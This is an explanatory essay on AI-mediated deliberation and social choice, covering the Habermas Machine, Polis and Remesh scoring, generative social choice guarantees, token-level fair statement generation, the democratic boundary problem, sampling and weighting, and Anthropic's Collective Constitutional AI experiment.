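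Their example is an automated moderator that must decide whether to remove "Napalm Girl", a famous war photograph of a naked child. Removing it would respect norms about protecting children but suppress a historical document. If the moderator counts the considerations for and against keeping the photograph, keeping it wins by two to one, because it is historically important and in the public domain. If a single objection rules an option out, neither option is acceptable.

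Asking the public doesn't remove this problem. A council that counts votes on the congestion charge leaves 1,000 people to weigh cleaner air against the cost to carers who need to drive, and each may weigh the two differently. The council must still choose a rule to combine their answers. Baum and Slavkovik argue that social aggregation moves the moral choices elsewhere, often out of sight. They don't reject it, but they want designers to state their assumptions and let people challenge them.

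Some matters may not be the group's to decide. For instance, a phone that flags images its owner finds offensive should arguably follow the owner's standards, not the average user's. The economist Amartya Sen proposed that individuals should have the final say on certain questions, but showed that no rule can always guarantee this while also meeting other desirable conditions.

### Whether agreement should be the goal

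Some democratic theorists have a different objection to AI mediation. They doubt that agreement is the purpose of political discussion. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), compares the Habermas Machine with a 2022 article by Habermas. Habermas expects people to enter a discussion open to agreement, but he calls consensus "unattainable" and holds that people can always challenge the outcome later. In the machine's design, agreement is the sign that the process has worked.

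Palomo Hernández goes further and overstates the case by saying that the design rules out ending without agreement. A group statement can record disagreement, and participants can give it a low rating. But the machine learned from statements that people rated highly, so a blunt report of deadlock would have to be popular to be selected.

His other main objection is that people take part only in private and in writing, so they never have to defend a view to someone who rejects it. He concludes that this is not deliberation, and that any change of mind comes from the machine's proposal rather than an exchange of arguments. In the experiments, people who only read one another's opinions did not move closer together, so the statements may have conveyed other people's reasons in a way that the raw opinions did not. This partly answers his objection, but showing what people lose when they never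 argue directly would require a comparison with an open discussion.

Palomo Hernández also criticises how the researchers chose the questions. A language model generated them from examples the researchers had written, and the researchers removed any that seemed likely to provoke offensive comments. The examples included a question about whether reading horoscopes is good for people, but none about regulating large technology companies. As he acknowledges, another organiser could let participants choose the questions, so this is a weakness of the experiments more than of the machine. He also grants that many of his criticisms apply to deliberation organised by humans, and that he studied the published design rather than the machine in use.

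### What happens between citizens

Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, makes a related objection in *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM. He imagines citizens in isolated pods who make policy by communicating only with a machine. They might approve the same statement without coming to understand, trust or respect one another. Sætra sees the friction of meeting people who disagree as part of the value of deliberation, because it helps people see the values behind an opposing view.

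The researchers measured agreement and endorsement, but not whether participants' attitudes to one another changed, so Sætra's objection remains untested. Researchers could test it by asking the drivers and residents in a group how much they respect each other before and after using the machine, and asking the same of a group that meets in person.

### Losing and carrying on

In the Noema essay *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*, Wichers argues that democracy's merit is that it "institutionalizes losing". She draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that some values, such as liberty and equality, conflict in ways that no amount of listening can resolve. Elections, courts and opposition parties let the losing side keep its place in politics and try again. She argues that people on the losing side of an algorithm have no such place, because its designers built their choices into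 the code and nobody can vote them out.

This objection is strong against an algorithm that makes the final decision, but weaker against a council that uses an AI mediator for advice, because residents could still vote the councillors out. Wichers replies that the code shapes what enters politics before anyone can contest it. Councillors can't be expected to weigh the carers' concern if the statement they receive leaves it out.

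### Whether language models serve democratic values

Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, assess four uses of language models against six reasons for valuing democracy and reach mixed conclusions. Democracy gives people an equal say, makes those in power answerable to them, and lets them take part in public life. It also helps people with conflicting interests live together, gives them chances to change their minds, and draws on what many people know.

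| Use | Possible benefit | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising responses | Officials can take in far more of them | Summaries may distort or omit views |
| Combining opinions into new statements | May reveal a compromise | The losing side can't inspect how the model reached the result |
| Representing individuals | Saves people time and effort | People don't meet opponents who might change their minds |
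| Facilitating discussion | Keeps the conversation on topic | Voters' unwillingness to take part is a bigger obstacle than a lack of facilitators |

Lazar and Manuali doubt that politics is short of proposals. People may approve a model's statement because it is vague enough to hide their disagreement, and participants in experiments have less at stake than people whose livelihoods depend on the outcome. They also ask why the losing side should accept the result. Someone who loses a majority vote can understand the rule and check the count, but someone whose opinion is left out of a group statement can't trace how the model turned many opinions into one text, and a second run might produce a different text.

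In the Habermas Machine, this problem affects the drafting and the predicted rankings more than the participants' own vote on the shortlist. A participant who lost the vote could check the count but would not know what the rejected drafts said. Publishing all the drafts would help, though it would not explain why the model wrote those drafts and not others.

Lazar and Manuali conclude that language models should not be used in formal democratic decisions, but could improve wider public debate by moderating online discussion, translating, and helping people find information. Their evidence that models summarise long texts poorly dates from 2024 and earlier, and models have improved greatly since, but the objection about the losing side doesn't depend on how capable the model is.

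### What is new about a language model

Aggregating opinion without AI involves the same kinds of choices. Committee chairs decide the order of votes, pollsters word questions, and each US state elects two senators regardless of its population. Civil servants who summarise consultations have biases too. If the alternative to an AI mediator is a tired official reading 10,000 letters, the mediator's lack of neutrality is not enough reason to reject it.

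Scale is one difference between human and AI summarisers. Lazar and Manuali argue that the biases of many human summarisers tend to cancel out, whereas a single model can repeat the same bias everywhere. Suppose 100 human mediators each shift their group's result by 5 percentage points, in random directions. The average shift across the groups would typically be about half a point. If one model shifts every group's result by 2 points in the same direction, the average shift is 2 points. The humans' biases would cancel less well if most mediators had the same background or training.

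Using one model for every group also makes its bias easier to find. Researchers can give it the same opinions hundreds of times, changing the order or wording, and compare the results. They can't do that with a human chair, who would remember the previous attempt. A fault in the model affects every group, but correcting it benefits all of them. This helps only if somebody runs the tests and the organiser acts on the results.

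A council can question or dismiss a biased official but can't hold a model responsible, so responsibility has to rest with the people who chose the model. They may face less scrutiny if the public assumes that a machine has no opinions. Sætra warns in Communications of the ACM that people who see AI-written statements as neutral may examine them less critically.

### Reporting disagreement as a result

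One reply to these objections is that an AI system can report where people disagree, how many are on each side and why, without having to produce agreement. Wichers herself thinks AI can map conflicts and trade-offs for politicians and citizens "without choosing a side". Her example is Team Mirai, a new Japanese party that used a chatbot to explain its policies before the 2026 lower house election. Voters asked it more than 38,000 questions and made over 6,000 suggestions, which helped the party identify a minority who doubted other parties' plans to cut the consumption tax. Team Mirai chose to represent them and won 11 seats with almost 7% of the vote.

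Mapping disagreement isn't neutral either. Wichers notes that Polis highlights statements with support across groups, so more divisive views get less attention. Team Mirai's published code also contained a list of blocked terms that limited what the chatbot would say on some issues. Even to list disagreements, somebody has to decide which ones are worth listing and which opinions count as the same.

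Still, a report of this kind can disclose what a single group statement would hide. If the city panel's preferences formed a cycle, the council could publish all three majorities instead of the one that suited it. With more participants, it could show which draft wins under each of several voting rules and give the objectors' main reasons. The councillors would then have to choose a policy themselves and defend it at the next election.

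## The case for formal guarantees of fair representation

Reporting disagreement leaves the decision to the councillors. If the council still wants the procedure to produce one statement or a short list, it can limit its power by committing to a rule before it sees anyone's answers. Supporters of this approach come mostly from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine individual preferences. They accept that somebody must choose the rule, but they want one that provably rules out certain unfair results.

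Experiments alone can't guarantee fair representation. In tests of the Habermas Machine, minority opinions received at least their proportional weight in the group statements, but Chooi and colleagues point out that this held only on average. The minority in a given group could still have had no influence. A proof covers every group that meets its assumptions, including untested ones.

### Options that nobody has written yet

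Voting theory traditionally starts from a fixed list of options. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the 2016 Brexit referendum, which offered voters the status quo or a clean break with the European Union. No compromise could win, however popular, because none was on the ballot.

When a language model drafts the options, there is no limit to how many it could write, and the best of 16 drafts may be much worse than one it didn't write. Nobody has rated a statement that doesn't exist yet, so the procedure must also predict what people would think of it from what they have already written. Fish and colleagues propose using language models both to write new options and to predict people's ratings of them, but the theorist still has to define what would make the result fair.

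### Five rules and three winners

Suppose a panel of six residents, three drivers and one carer rates three drafts about the congestion charge on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Draft | Each resident | Each driver | The carer |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Y | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Z | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The council could use any of these rules:

- **Average rating:** add up the ratings and divide by ten.
- **Approval above a threshold:** count the people who rate the draft at, say, 6 or more.
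- **Best worst-off rating:** choose the draft whose lowest rating is highest.
- **Product of ratings:** multiply all ten ratings together. Economists call this Nash welfare, after the mathematician John Nash.
- **Group-aware consensus:** for each opinion group, divide the number who agree plus one by the number who voted plus two, then multiply the results. This is the measure Polis uses.

For group-aware consensus, the residents, the drivers and the carer are the three opinion groups, and a rating of 6 or more counts as agreement.

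| Rule | X | Y | Z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | (60 + 6 + 2) / 10 = 6.8 | (36 + 18 + 3) / 10 = 5.7 | (30 + 15 + 5) / 10 = 5.0 | X |
| Approval | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | Y |
| Worst-off | 2 | 3 | 5 | Z |
| Product | 10⁶ × 2⁴ = 16,000,000 | 6⁹ × 3 = 30,233,088 | 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 | Y |
| Group-aware | 7/8 × 1/5 × 1/3 = 0.058 | 7/8 × 4/5 × 1/3 = 0.233 | 1/8 × 1/5 × 1/3 = 0.008 | Y |

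X wins on average because the residents' enthusiasm outweighs the other four people's dislike. Approval counts a 10 the same as a 6, so it ignores enthusiasm. The worst-off rule depends only on the lowest rating, so it favors raising one person from 3 to 5 even if six people fall from 10 to 5. The product of the ratings is a compromise between the average and the worst-off rule. Raising a rating from 2 to 4 doubles the product, just as raising one from 5 to 10 does, so each extra point counts for more when it goes to someone dissatisfied.

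Small adjustments to a rule can also change the winner. If the approval threshold falls from 6 to 5, all ten people approve of Z, which then wins under both approval and group-aware consensus. Bakker and colleagues used a family of formulas that includes the average, the product and the worst-off rule, with α setting the extra weight for the people who agree least. With these ratings, X wins when α is below about 0.8, Y wins between about 0.8 and 4, and Z wins above that. An organiser can use this freedom for a good purpose, and Tessler and colleagues suggest in their essay that the rule could be deliberately designed to amplify minority voices. But the organiser should choose α before seeing the ratings.

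### Group-aware consensus and the choice of groups

The measure in the last row of the table is meant to prevent a "tyranny of the majority", according to *Group Informed Consensus*, a page by the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis. If three large groups each agree at 75%, the score is about 0.42. If two agree unanimously and the third at only 10%, the score falls to about 0.10, even if the third group is much smaller than the others. The added one and two matter most when there are few votes. With no votes, the formula gives a group an agreement rate of one half, and the carer's lone disagreement counts as one third instead of reducing the product to zero.

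Remesh, a platform that the United Nations has used for peacebuilding in Libya, scores a statement by its lowest approval rate in any group, instead of multiplying the rates as Polis does. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) shows how the two methods can rank statements differently. For example, two statements might each have 60 supporters across a group of 70 people and a group of 30. The first has 42 supporters in the larger group and 18 in the smaller, which is 60% of each. The second has 30 in each group, which is 43% of the larger and all of the smaller. Remesh ranks the first statement higher, with a score of 0.60 against 0.43, while Polis ranks the second higher, with 0.43 against 0.36. Both platforms reward support across groups, but Remesh favours equal rates of support and Polis favours equal numbers of supporters.

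Both measures also depend on how the software or the organiser divides people into groups. Blair and colleagues tested the Polis measure on data from 2,836 French voters in the 2007 presidential election. Of these voters, 47% approved of the centrist François Bayrou, but the measure ranked him 11th of 12 candidates because of how the clustering divided the voters. The researchers grouped everyone once, at the end, whereas Polis updates its groups as votes arrive, so he might have ranked differently in a live conversation. The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges that the measure can vary considerably with the groups, and says on its page *Opinion Group* that there is no single right way to find them.

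Blair and colleagues therefore propose measures that don't rely on a single set of groups. To score a statement, they take each of the other statements in turn, split people into those who approved of it and those who didn't, and check how well the statement being scored does on both sides. They then average the results over all the splits. In one version, a statement scores highly if it has many supporters who usually disagree with one another. Both measures ranked Bayrou first.

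Missing votes, which are common on Polis, also affected the new measures' rankings less. When the researchers deleted votes from the French data to imitate the way Polis chooses what to show people, the new measures' rankings stayed close to those from the complete data. At low voting rates, the Polis measure's ranking tended to run opposite to its ranking from the complete data.

### A veto in proportion to size

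Chooi and colleagues give a guarantee to every possible coalition of participants instead of to fixed groups. Their rule, the proportional veto core, comes from work by the economist Hervé Moulin in the 1980s. A coalition with a fraction s of the participants can block a statement if all its members prefer more than a fraction 1 − s of the possible statements to it. The 100 carers among the city's 1,000 residents could block a draft if they all preferred more than 90% of the possible drafts to it. For a coalition of 600, the threshold would be 40%.

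One way to find a statement that no coalition can block is to draw a large number of drafts from the model, then repeatedly pick a participant at random and strike out the remaining draft that this person likes least, until one is left. Because the drafts are only a sample of everything the model could write, Chooi and colleagues allow a margin of error, ε, which they add to the share that a coalition needs. The number of drafts needed grows in proportion to 1/ε², apart from a logarithmic factor, but doesn't depend on the number of participants.

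Guaranteeing the margin can still take many drafts. For an ε of 0.1 and 95% confidence, their formula requires about 10,800, compared with 16 in each of the Habermas Machine's simulated elections. The larger number covers the worst case, and fewer may often be enough. But nobody could find their least favourite among thousands of drafts, so a model would have to predict most of the choices.

The veto also addresses a weakness in the Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses partly because near-identical drafts don't distort its result. Suppose the model writes 99 neutral drafts that everyone considers interchangeable and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insulting draft, the Schulze method selects it. Under the veto rule, any group of more than 10 of the 1,000 residents who all preferred the neutral drafts could block it.

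The guarantee depends on what the model tends to write, because that determines what counts as 90% of the possible drafts. If the model rarely mentions carers, most drafts will be about equally bad for them, so carers will seldom prefer 90% of the drafts to any particular one. Chooi and colleagues recognise that participants must find the source of the drafts broadly acceptable. They suggest using a model chosen for its neutrality, or asking the model to write from the viewpoint of randomly selected participants, though either option requires the organiser to make another choice.

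The researchers tested the idea on simulated data, in which ChatGPT supplied both the statements and the preferences of invented people. The Schulze method sometimes chose statements that fell far short of the veto standard. A language model asked to write a common-ground statement usually did well, but it did much worse when the researchers hadn't adapted it to the population. The results show how the rules behave, but the test didn't measure whether real minorities would feel better represented.

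### Generative social choice

Fish and colleagues avoid the search for a single statement. They aim for a short list, or slate, that represents different opinions in proportion to how many people hold them. Their procedure puts two kinds of query to a language model:

- A **discriminative query** names a person and a statement, and the model predicts how highly the person would rate it.
- A **generative query** names a set of people and a number r, and the model writes the statement whose r-th highest rating among them is as high as possible.

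With ten people and r = 10, the generative query searches for a statement that even the least satisfied person likes, while with r = 1 it can return a statement that suits only one person.

Suppose there are 100 participants and the organiser wants five statements, each representing 20 people. The procedure first searches for the statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible. It assigns this statement to the 20 people who are predicted to like it most, sets them aside, and repeats the process with the remaining 80. After five rounds, everyone has been assigned a statement.

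If the model answers every query perfectly, the slate satisfies balanced justified representation. Under this condition, no group of 20 or more people would all rate some other statement at or above a certain level while each rating their assigned statement below it.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose 20 people would all rate some statement at 5 or more, but each was given one they rate below 5. At the start of the round in which the procedure set aside the first of them, all 20 were still available, so the query must have found a statement that at least 20 people rate at 5 or more. The procedure gave that statement to its 20 strongest supporters, so the person set aside in that round must rate it at 5 or more, which contradicts the assumption.

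The condition protects a minority only if it is large enough and its members agree enough to like the same statement. With 1,000 residents and five statements, a group needs at least 200 members, so the 100 carers would qualify only if the slate had at least ten statements. Even then, only one of them has to receive a statement as good as the one they could all have supported, so the other 99 could still be badly represented.

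Scale is another difficulty because a generative query about 1,000 people requires the model to process all their opinions at once. Fish and colleagues proved that if each query can cover only an eighth of the participants, some conceivable patterns of opinion would require an impractical number of queries, though they consider such patterns unrealistic. If opinions vary in a limited number of ways, random samples are enough, and the sample size doesn't depend on the population. It grows with the fourth power of the number of statements, so doubling the slate from five to ten could multiply the sample size by about 16.

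### The abortion trial

A later version of the paper reports an August 2024 trial. The researchers asked 100 US residents to write about abortion and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to produce a slate of five statements. Three supported abortion rights and one opposed them. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship.

Another 100 people then rated the statements. The researchers assigned 20 of them to each statement in the way that gave the highest average rating. Of the 100, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well".

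The formal procedure accounts for only part of this result, because a simpler method with no guarantee came close. The researchers also gave GPT-4o all the original answers and asked it for five statements. With that slate, 78 people chose one of the top two ratings and three rated their statement below "well". The researchers then tested each slate by looking for groups whose members would all have been better served by the same statement from the other slate. The largest such group had five people when they tested the formal slate and nine when they tested the simple one, both well short of the 20 needed to break the condition. They could check only the statements on the two slates, so this doesn't prove that either slate met the condition.

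### When the model's answers are wrong

The proof assumes perfect answers, but the model's predictions missed people's actual ratings by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. In a follow-up with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) calculate how much such errors weaken the guarantee. If predicted ratings are off by at most β points, and people's ratings of a generated statement fall at most δ points short of what the procedure asked for, the procedure can protect a group only against a shortfall of more than 2β + δ points.

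If β and δ are both 1, the margin is 3 points. A group whose members would all rate some statement at 6 could get statements they rate at only 3, and the weakened guarantee would still hold. Boehmer and colleagues proved that no procedure can guarantee a smaller margin with errors of that size. An average error of 0.93 also means some predictions are off by more than a point, so the true β is larger than that average. If the model finds statements with only half the possible support, a group must also be twice as large to be guaranteed protection.

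These are worst-case limits, and in simulations with random errors the procedure did much better. A more capable model than GPT-4o would presumably make smaller errors, and the same proof would then give a stronger guarantee. But the organiser can't know how strong the guarantee is without measuring the errors, which may be larger for some people than for others.

Boehmer and colleagues also replaced the fixed number of statements with a limit on total words. Suppose nine people support a policy and one opposes it. A slate with one sentence for each side makes opinion look evenly divided. Under their rule, the supporters get nine tenths of the words. This extends the guarantee to one aspect of framing, the amount of space each view receives, but not to how persuasively the model presents it.

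They tested the system on reviews of medicines and on Polis comments about improving the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky. For Bowling Green, the system's slate scored an average of 3.54 out of 6, compared with 3.06 for a slate that GPT-4o wrote directly from the same comments. GPT-4o, given different instructions, produced the scores, not the people who had written the comments. The scores also correlated only weakly with the predictions the system had used to build its slate, so at least one of the two must be a poor guide to people's real opinions.

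### Building a statement word by word

All these procedures use a rule to judge statements after the model has finished writing them. Blair and Larson (2026), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, argue that this gives the model hidden control, because nobody can see why it emphasised some opinions or made certain compromises. They instead apply the fairness rule each time the model adds a token (a word or part of a word).

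A language model represents each participant and is given that person's opinion. Another model proposes next words, and each participant's model estimates how likely that person would be to continue the text with them. A person's score for the finished statement is the product of the likelihoods from each step.

In their example, one person wants solar power and the other wants nuclear. Both stand-ins give "invest in clean energy" a likelihood of 0.7. The solar supporter's stand-in gives the ending "with a diverse portfolio" 0.8, and the other gives it 0.9. Multiplying by 0.7 gives total scores of 0.56 and 0.63. The ending "prioritizing solar" scores 0.49 and 0.14 in total, while "go nuclear" scores 0.20 and 0.60. The diverse portfolio statement wins under the worst-off rule because its lower score, 0.56, is higher than the others' lower scores of 0.14 and 0.20.

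Choosing the most acceptable word at each step could lead to vague hedging. A controversial opening might become acceptable once a qualification follows, but a system that looks only one word ahead would never reach that qualification. Blair and Larson therefore use methods that either look several words ahead or keep several partial statements and extend the best ones.

Blair and Larson proved a guarantee only for a lottery over statements, not for a single statement chosen without one. The system chooses the probabilities that maximise the product of everyone's expected scores. No coalition could then use its proportional share of the probability to make at least one member better off without making another member worse off. If six people want the charge, four oppose it and no draft appeals to both sides, the lottery would choose a statement for the charge 60% of the time. Both sides get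 a fair chance, but the council still publishes a statement that one side rejects.

The lottery's guarantee also covers only the statements the system considers. The number of possible statements grows so quickly with length that the system has to leave most out, and Blair and Larson proved no limit exists on how much everyone could lose as a result. The model that proposes the next words therefore still influences what the group can agree on.

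They compared their single-statement methods with the Habermas Machine on three questions from its dataset. For each statement, they measured how unexpected its wording was to each participant's stand-in and reported the figure for the worst-off participant, where a lower figure is better.

| Method | Average score for the worst-off participant |
|---|---|
| Keeping several partial statements | 2.87 |
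| Looking several words ahead | 4.18 |
| Best of four complete drafts | 6.35 |
| Habermas Machine method with the newer model | 9.67 |
| Original Habermas Machine statements | 15.69 |

The gap between 2.87 and 15.69 exaggerates the advantage. The original statements came from Chinchilla, while the stand-ins and the other methods all used Llama 3.1, a small model from Meta. Llama may assign a low probability to Chinchilla's wording regardless of what it says about the issue, as Blair and Larson partly acknowledge. Comparing with the score of 9.67 is fairer, but it still favours the new methods because they searched for statements that would do well on this measure.

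No participants rated the new statements. When Blair and Larson compared the same kind of score with 42 people's ratings of statements about abortion, the correlation was fairly low, though it rose as the model received more of each person's opinion. The experiment shows that the search can find statements that score well with the stand-ins, but not that the least satisfied person would prefer the result. Blair and Larson recommend using the statements as material for discussion rather than as binding decisions.

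### What the proofs leave out

Formal guarantees address a real problem. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), a study of rules for deciding what a society consents to, found in experiments that rules without guarantees allowed results that some coalition had grounds to block. But its analysis assumes that people vote truthfully.

A rule that gives dissatisfied people more influence can also reward them for overstating their dissatisfaction. In the example with ten people, Y wins under the product rule if everyone is honest. If the carer, who prefers Z, exaggerates by rating Z at 10 and the other two drafts at 1, the products become 8,000,000 for X, 10,077,696 for Y and 19,531,250 for Z. One person has then changed the winner from Y to Z. The average would still select X.

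A proof also cannot correct the choice of participants. If the council recruits no commuters, the slate can represent the pool perfectly and still omit commuters' views. The guarantee applies to whatever ratings the procedure receives, including dishonest ones and ones predicted by a model.

Even with rules that escape Arrow's theorem, the council must choose between guarantees. Under the veto rule, it looks for one statement that no sizeable minority strongly opposes, while the slate gives large groups their own statements, which may contradict one another. Mathematics can't determine which guarantee the city needs, but a formal rule gives the council a way to make a public commitment that others can check. If it announces its rule, threshold and number of statements in advance, it can't change them later to favour the charge without people noticing.

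Fish and colleagues suggest a further safeguard, which they call "trust, but verify". Participants would vote on the model's slate alongside statements that other participants had written, and the council would adopt the slate only if none of those statements revealed a large enough group that the slate failed to represent. Real ratings would replace the predicted ones where errors matter most. Residents would have more to read, and the check could find a failure only if one of them had written a statement that exposed it.

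## Who is in the pool, and whether a model may speak for the absent

People can correct a slate only if the council has asked them to, which excludes any commuter it never recruited. The council has to decide whose preferences should count, then find a pool that resembles those people.

### People affected, people bound and people who use the system

Political philosophers call the question of who should take part in a democratic decision the boundary problem. *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* (Arrhenius, 2004) defends the all-affected principle, under which everyone whom a decision relevantly affects should have some influence over it. Arrhenius imagines the US government holding a referendum on where to test a nuclear weapon. A test over the Nevada desert would spread fallout on Americans, while a test near the Mexican border would spread it on Mexicans. If only US citizens vote,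 they will choose the site near the border, and a rule that gives only citizens a say provides no reason to call the result undemocratic.

Arrhenius says that, under this principle, the school curriculum in Waco, Texas, is no business of Icelanders, but the teachers' hairspray is if it damages the ozone layer. The political theorist Frederick Whelan objected that the principle would require a different electorate for every decision. Arrhenius agrees that this is impossible in practice, but thinks the principle can still serve as an ideal for judging practical arrangements. On this view, the council needn't build a new electorate for the congestion charge, but it should ask how far its pool differs from the people the charge would affect.

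Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, doubts that being affected by a decision gives someone a right to take part in it. Job applicants have a great deal at stake in an appointment, but that doesn't entitle them to sit on the selection committee. He argues that affected people are generally entitled to have their interests considered, sometimes to be consulted, and more rarely to have a vote. For deciding who gets a vote, he prefers the all-subjected principle, which gives a say to the people bound by a body's decisions. People who live under a whole set of enforceable laws risk being dominated by those who make them, and a say in making those laws gives them some protection.

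One could also give standing to a system's users. They know how it works in practice and have to put up with its faults. But users can often leave, which makes their claim weaker than that of people who must obey a law, and a pool of users omits anyone who stays away because the system serves them badly. In the invented city, the three approaches would produce different pools:

| People | Affected by the charge | Subject to the council's decisions | Drive in the centre |
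|---|---|---|---|
| Residents who drive into the centre | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Residents who don't drive | Yes, through traffic and air quality | Yes | No |
| Commuters from neighbouring towns | Yes | Partly: they would pay, but few of the council's other rules bind them | Yes |
| Villagers on a road that drivers would use to avoid the charge | Yes | No | No |

Almost everyone in a pool of users would have to pay. Under Miller's distinction, the council could instead consult the villagers without giving them a vote. The distinction is harder to apply to the commuters.

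Neither principle has won general acceptance. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) argue that even the most credible version of the all-subjected principle has faults. Song rejects both principles in *The boundary problem in democratic theory* because they neglect the conditions that democracy needs, and argues that the state should set the boundary.

Companies that train language models face the same question on a larger scale. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) criticises the assumption that humanity has one set of values for a model to follow, and counts people whom a system affects only indirectly among its stakeholders, such as a job applicant who has never used the model that a recruiter uses to sort CVs. Users and the wider public may still share some concerns. When Anthropic, the company that makes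 the Claude models, surveyed Americans about possible harms from AI, 64% were worried about job loss and 56% about people losing the ability to think for themselves. Both fears were also among the most common in its study of 81,000 Claude users, but Anthropic had to ask both groups to learn that they agreed.

### Why a vote cannot decide who votes

Suppose the council holds a vote on whether 400 commuters should join 1,000 residents in the pool. If only the residents vote, they reject the proposal by 600 to 400. If the commuters also vote and all favor joining, it passes by 800 to 600, so in both cases the voters approve the electorate they already form.

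Handing the decision to another body doesn't help, Miller explains, because somebody must first choose that body's members, and so on without end. Some philosophers conclude that any boundary is arbitrary and that we may as well keep the ones we have. Others conclude that excluded people may always challenge the boundary. Miller finds both views unsatisfactory because redrawing boundaries has sometimes improved democracy, but constant dispute over them could stop it from working.

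Arrhenius thinks the regress is a problem only if democracy is understood as a procedure. If democracy is instead an ideal about who should have influence, that ideal can identify the right electorate before anyone votes. But applying the ideal requires an account of people's interests, which is also open to dispute.

Even people with standing may have no influence. Miller points out that the existing majority may outvote newcomers, or harden its position in response to them. Adding 100 commuters to a pool of 1,000 residents may change nothing under a rule that follows the average rating, but under the proportional veto those 100 could block a draft if they strongly preferred most of the alternatives to it.

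### Four ways to recruit a pool

Even if everyone agreed on who should have standing, the council could not ask half a million people to write an opinion and criticise a draft. It has several ways to recruit a smaller group.

| Method | Who enters the pool | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Open invitation | Anyone who sees the invitation and responds | Campaigners and people with strong views can dominate |
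| Crowdsourcing panel | People who have signed up for paid online tasks | Omits everyone who doesn't do such work |
| Quota sample | Willing people, until each age group, income band and so on is full | Matches the public only on the characteristics that have quotas |
| Random selection | People whom a lottery draws from a list of the public | Many of them decline |

An open invitation is cheap and can reach someone whose problem the council hadn't thought of, so it is a good way to collect ideas, but it is a poor way to estimate how many people hold them. A crowdsourcing panel can supply participants within hours, and quotas can make it look more like the public.

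Unlike the other methods, random selection lets statisticians calculate how far off the result is likely to be by chance alone. With 1,000 people and no refusals, the reported level of support will usually be within about three percentage points of the true level.

Refusals can distort the pool much more than chance can. Suppose the public is evenly split on the charge and the council writes to 20,000 people at random, half of them supporters. If 8% of supporters and 4% of opponents accept, the pool has 800 supporters and 400 opponents, and support appears to be 67%. Organisers of citizens' assemblies often draw a second lottery among those who accept, to match the public's age, income and other characteristics. That lottery won't correct the imbalance unless willingness to take part varies with one of those characteristics.

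### What weighting can and cannot repair

If a group is overrepresented in the sample, the council can give each of its members less weight. Suppose 1,000 people respond. Group P, who don't own a car, make up 80% of respondents, and 70% of Group P favour the charge. Group Q, who own a car, make up the other 20%, and 20% of Group Q favour it. Each group makes up half of the city's public.

| | Group P | Group Q | Total |
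|---|---|---|---|
| People in the sample | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| In favour | 560 | 40 | 600 (60%) |
| Weight (share of public ÷ share of sample) | 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 | 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 | |
| In favour after weighting | 350 | 100 | 450 (45%) |

The council would have announced a clear majority for a policy that most of the public opposes. But the corrected figure depends heavily on the 200 car owners. If ten of them changed their minds, the weighted result would move by 2.5 points, compared with one point before weighting.

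The calculation assumes that the car owners who responded think like those who didn't. If support among all car owners is actually 10%, support across the city is 40%, and the council couldn't detect the error from the sample. The council must also know which respondents own cars and how many people in the city do. If nobody from a group is in the sample, weighting can't add that group's views, because there are no responses to weight.

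Weighting also can't add reasons that nobody in the pool gave. Counting the 200 car owners as 500 corrects a tally of votes. But if none of them is a carer who has to drive into the centre at short notice, an AI mediator will find no mention of that problem in their opinions, however much weight it gives them.

### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, faced these choices in 2023, when they asked members of the American public to help write rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trains its models to follow a "constitution", which at the time was a list of principles compiled by its employees. According to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), the team considered recruiting people by advertising on social media, publishing opinion articles, asking their own contacts, or starting with groups such as Black in AI and letting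 members bring in others. They instead chose a sample of US adults from a survey company, PureSpectrum, and acknowledged that it was small and did not represent the world.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a sample of 1,002 people that reflected the adult population in age, gender, income and geography. The sample had no quota for race because PureSpectrum's demographic tools did not allow one.

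The team also screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI. To qualify, a person had to select it both from a list of topics they had discussed with friends or family in the past month and from a list of subjects they had read news articles about in the past four months. The team added this screening because confused participants in pilots without it had submitted off-topic statements. Huang and colleagues assumed that it would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But having heard of ChatGPT is a much easier test to pass than having recently read about generative AI and discussed it. The screening may well have excluded most of the public, including people whom AI could still affect, for example when they apply for a loan from a bank that uses a chatbot. Weighting the responses could not correct for their absence.

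Participants used a modified version of Polis to vote on one another's statements, and each person had to vote on 30 statements before adding any. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that training could not meet, such as having the AI report illegal activity. This left 275 statements. Polis found two opinion groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. The researchers ranked the statements by group-aware consensus and worked down the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest-ranked statement they kept scored 0.723, which corresponds to about 85% agreement in each group.

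A threshold of this kind keeps only the principles that participants share. One group wanted the AI to put the common good ahead of individual rights and another wanted the reverse, so neither principle entered the public constitution. About half of the concepts and values in the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's, but the public version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities.

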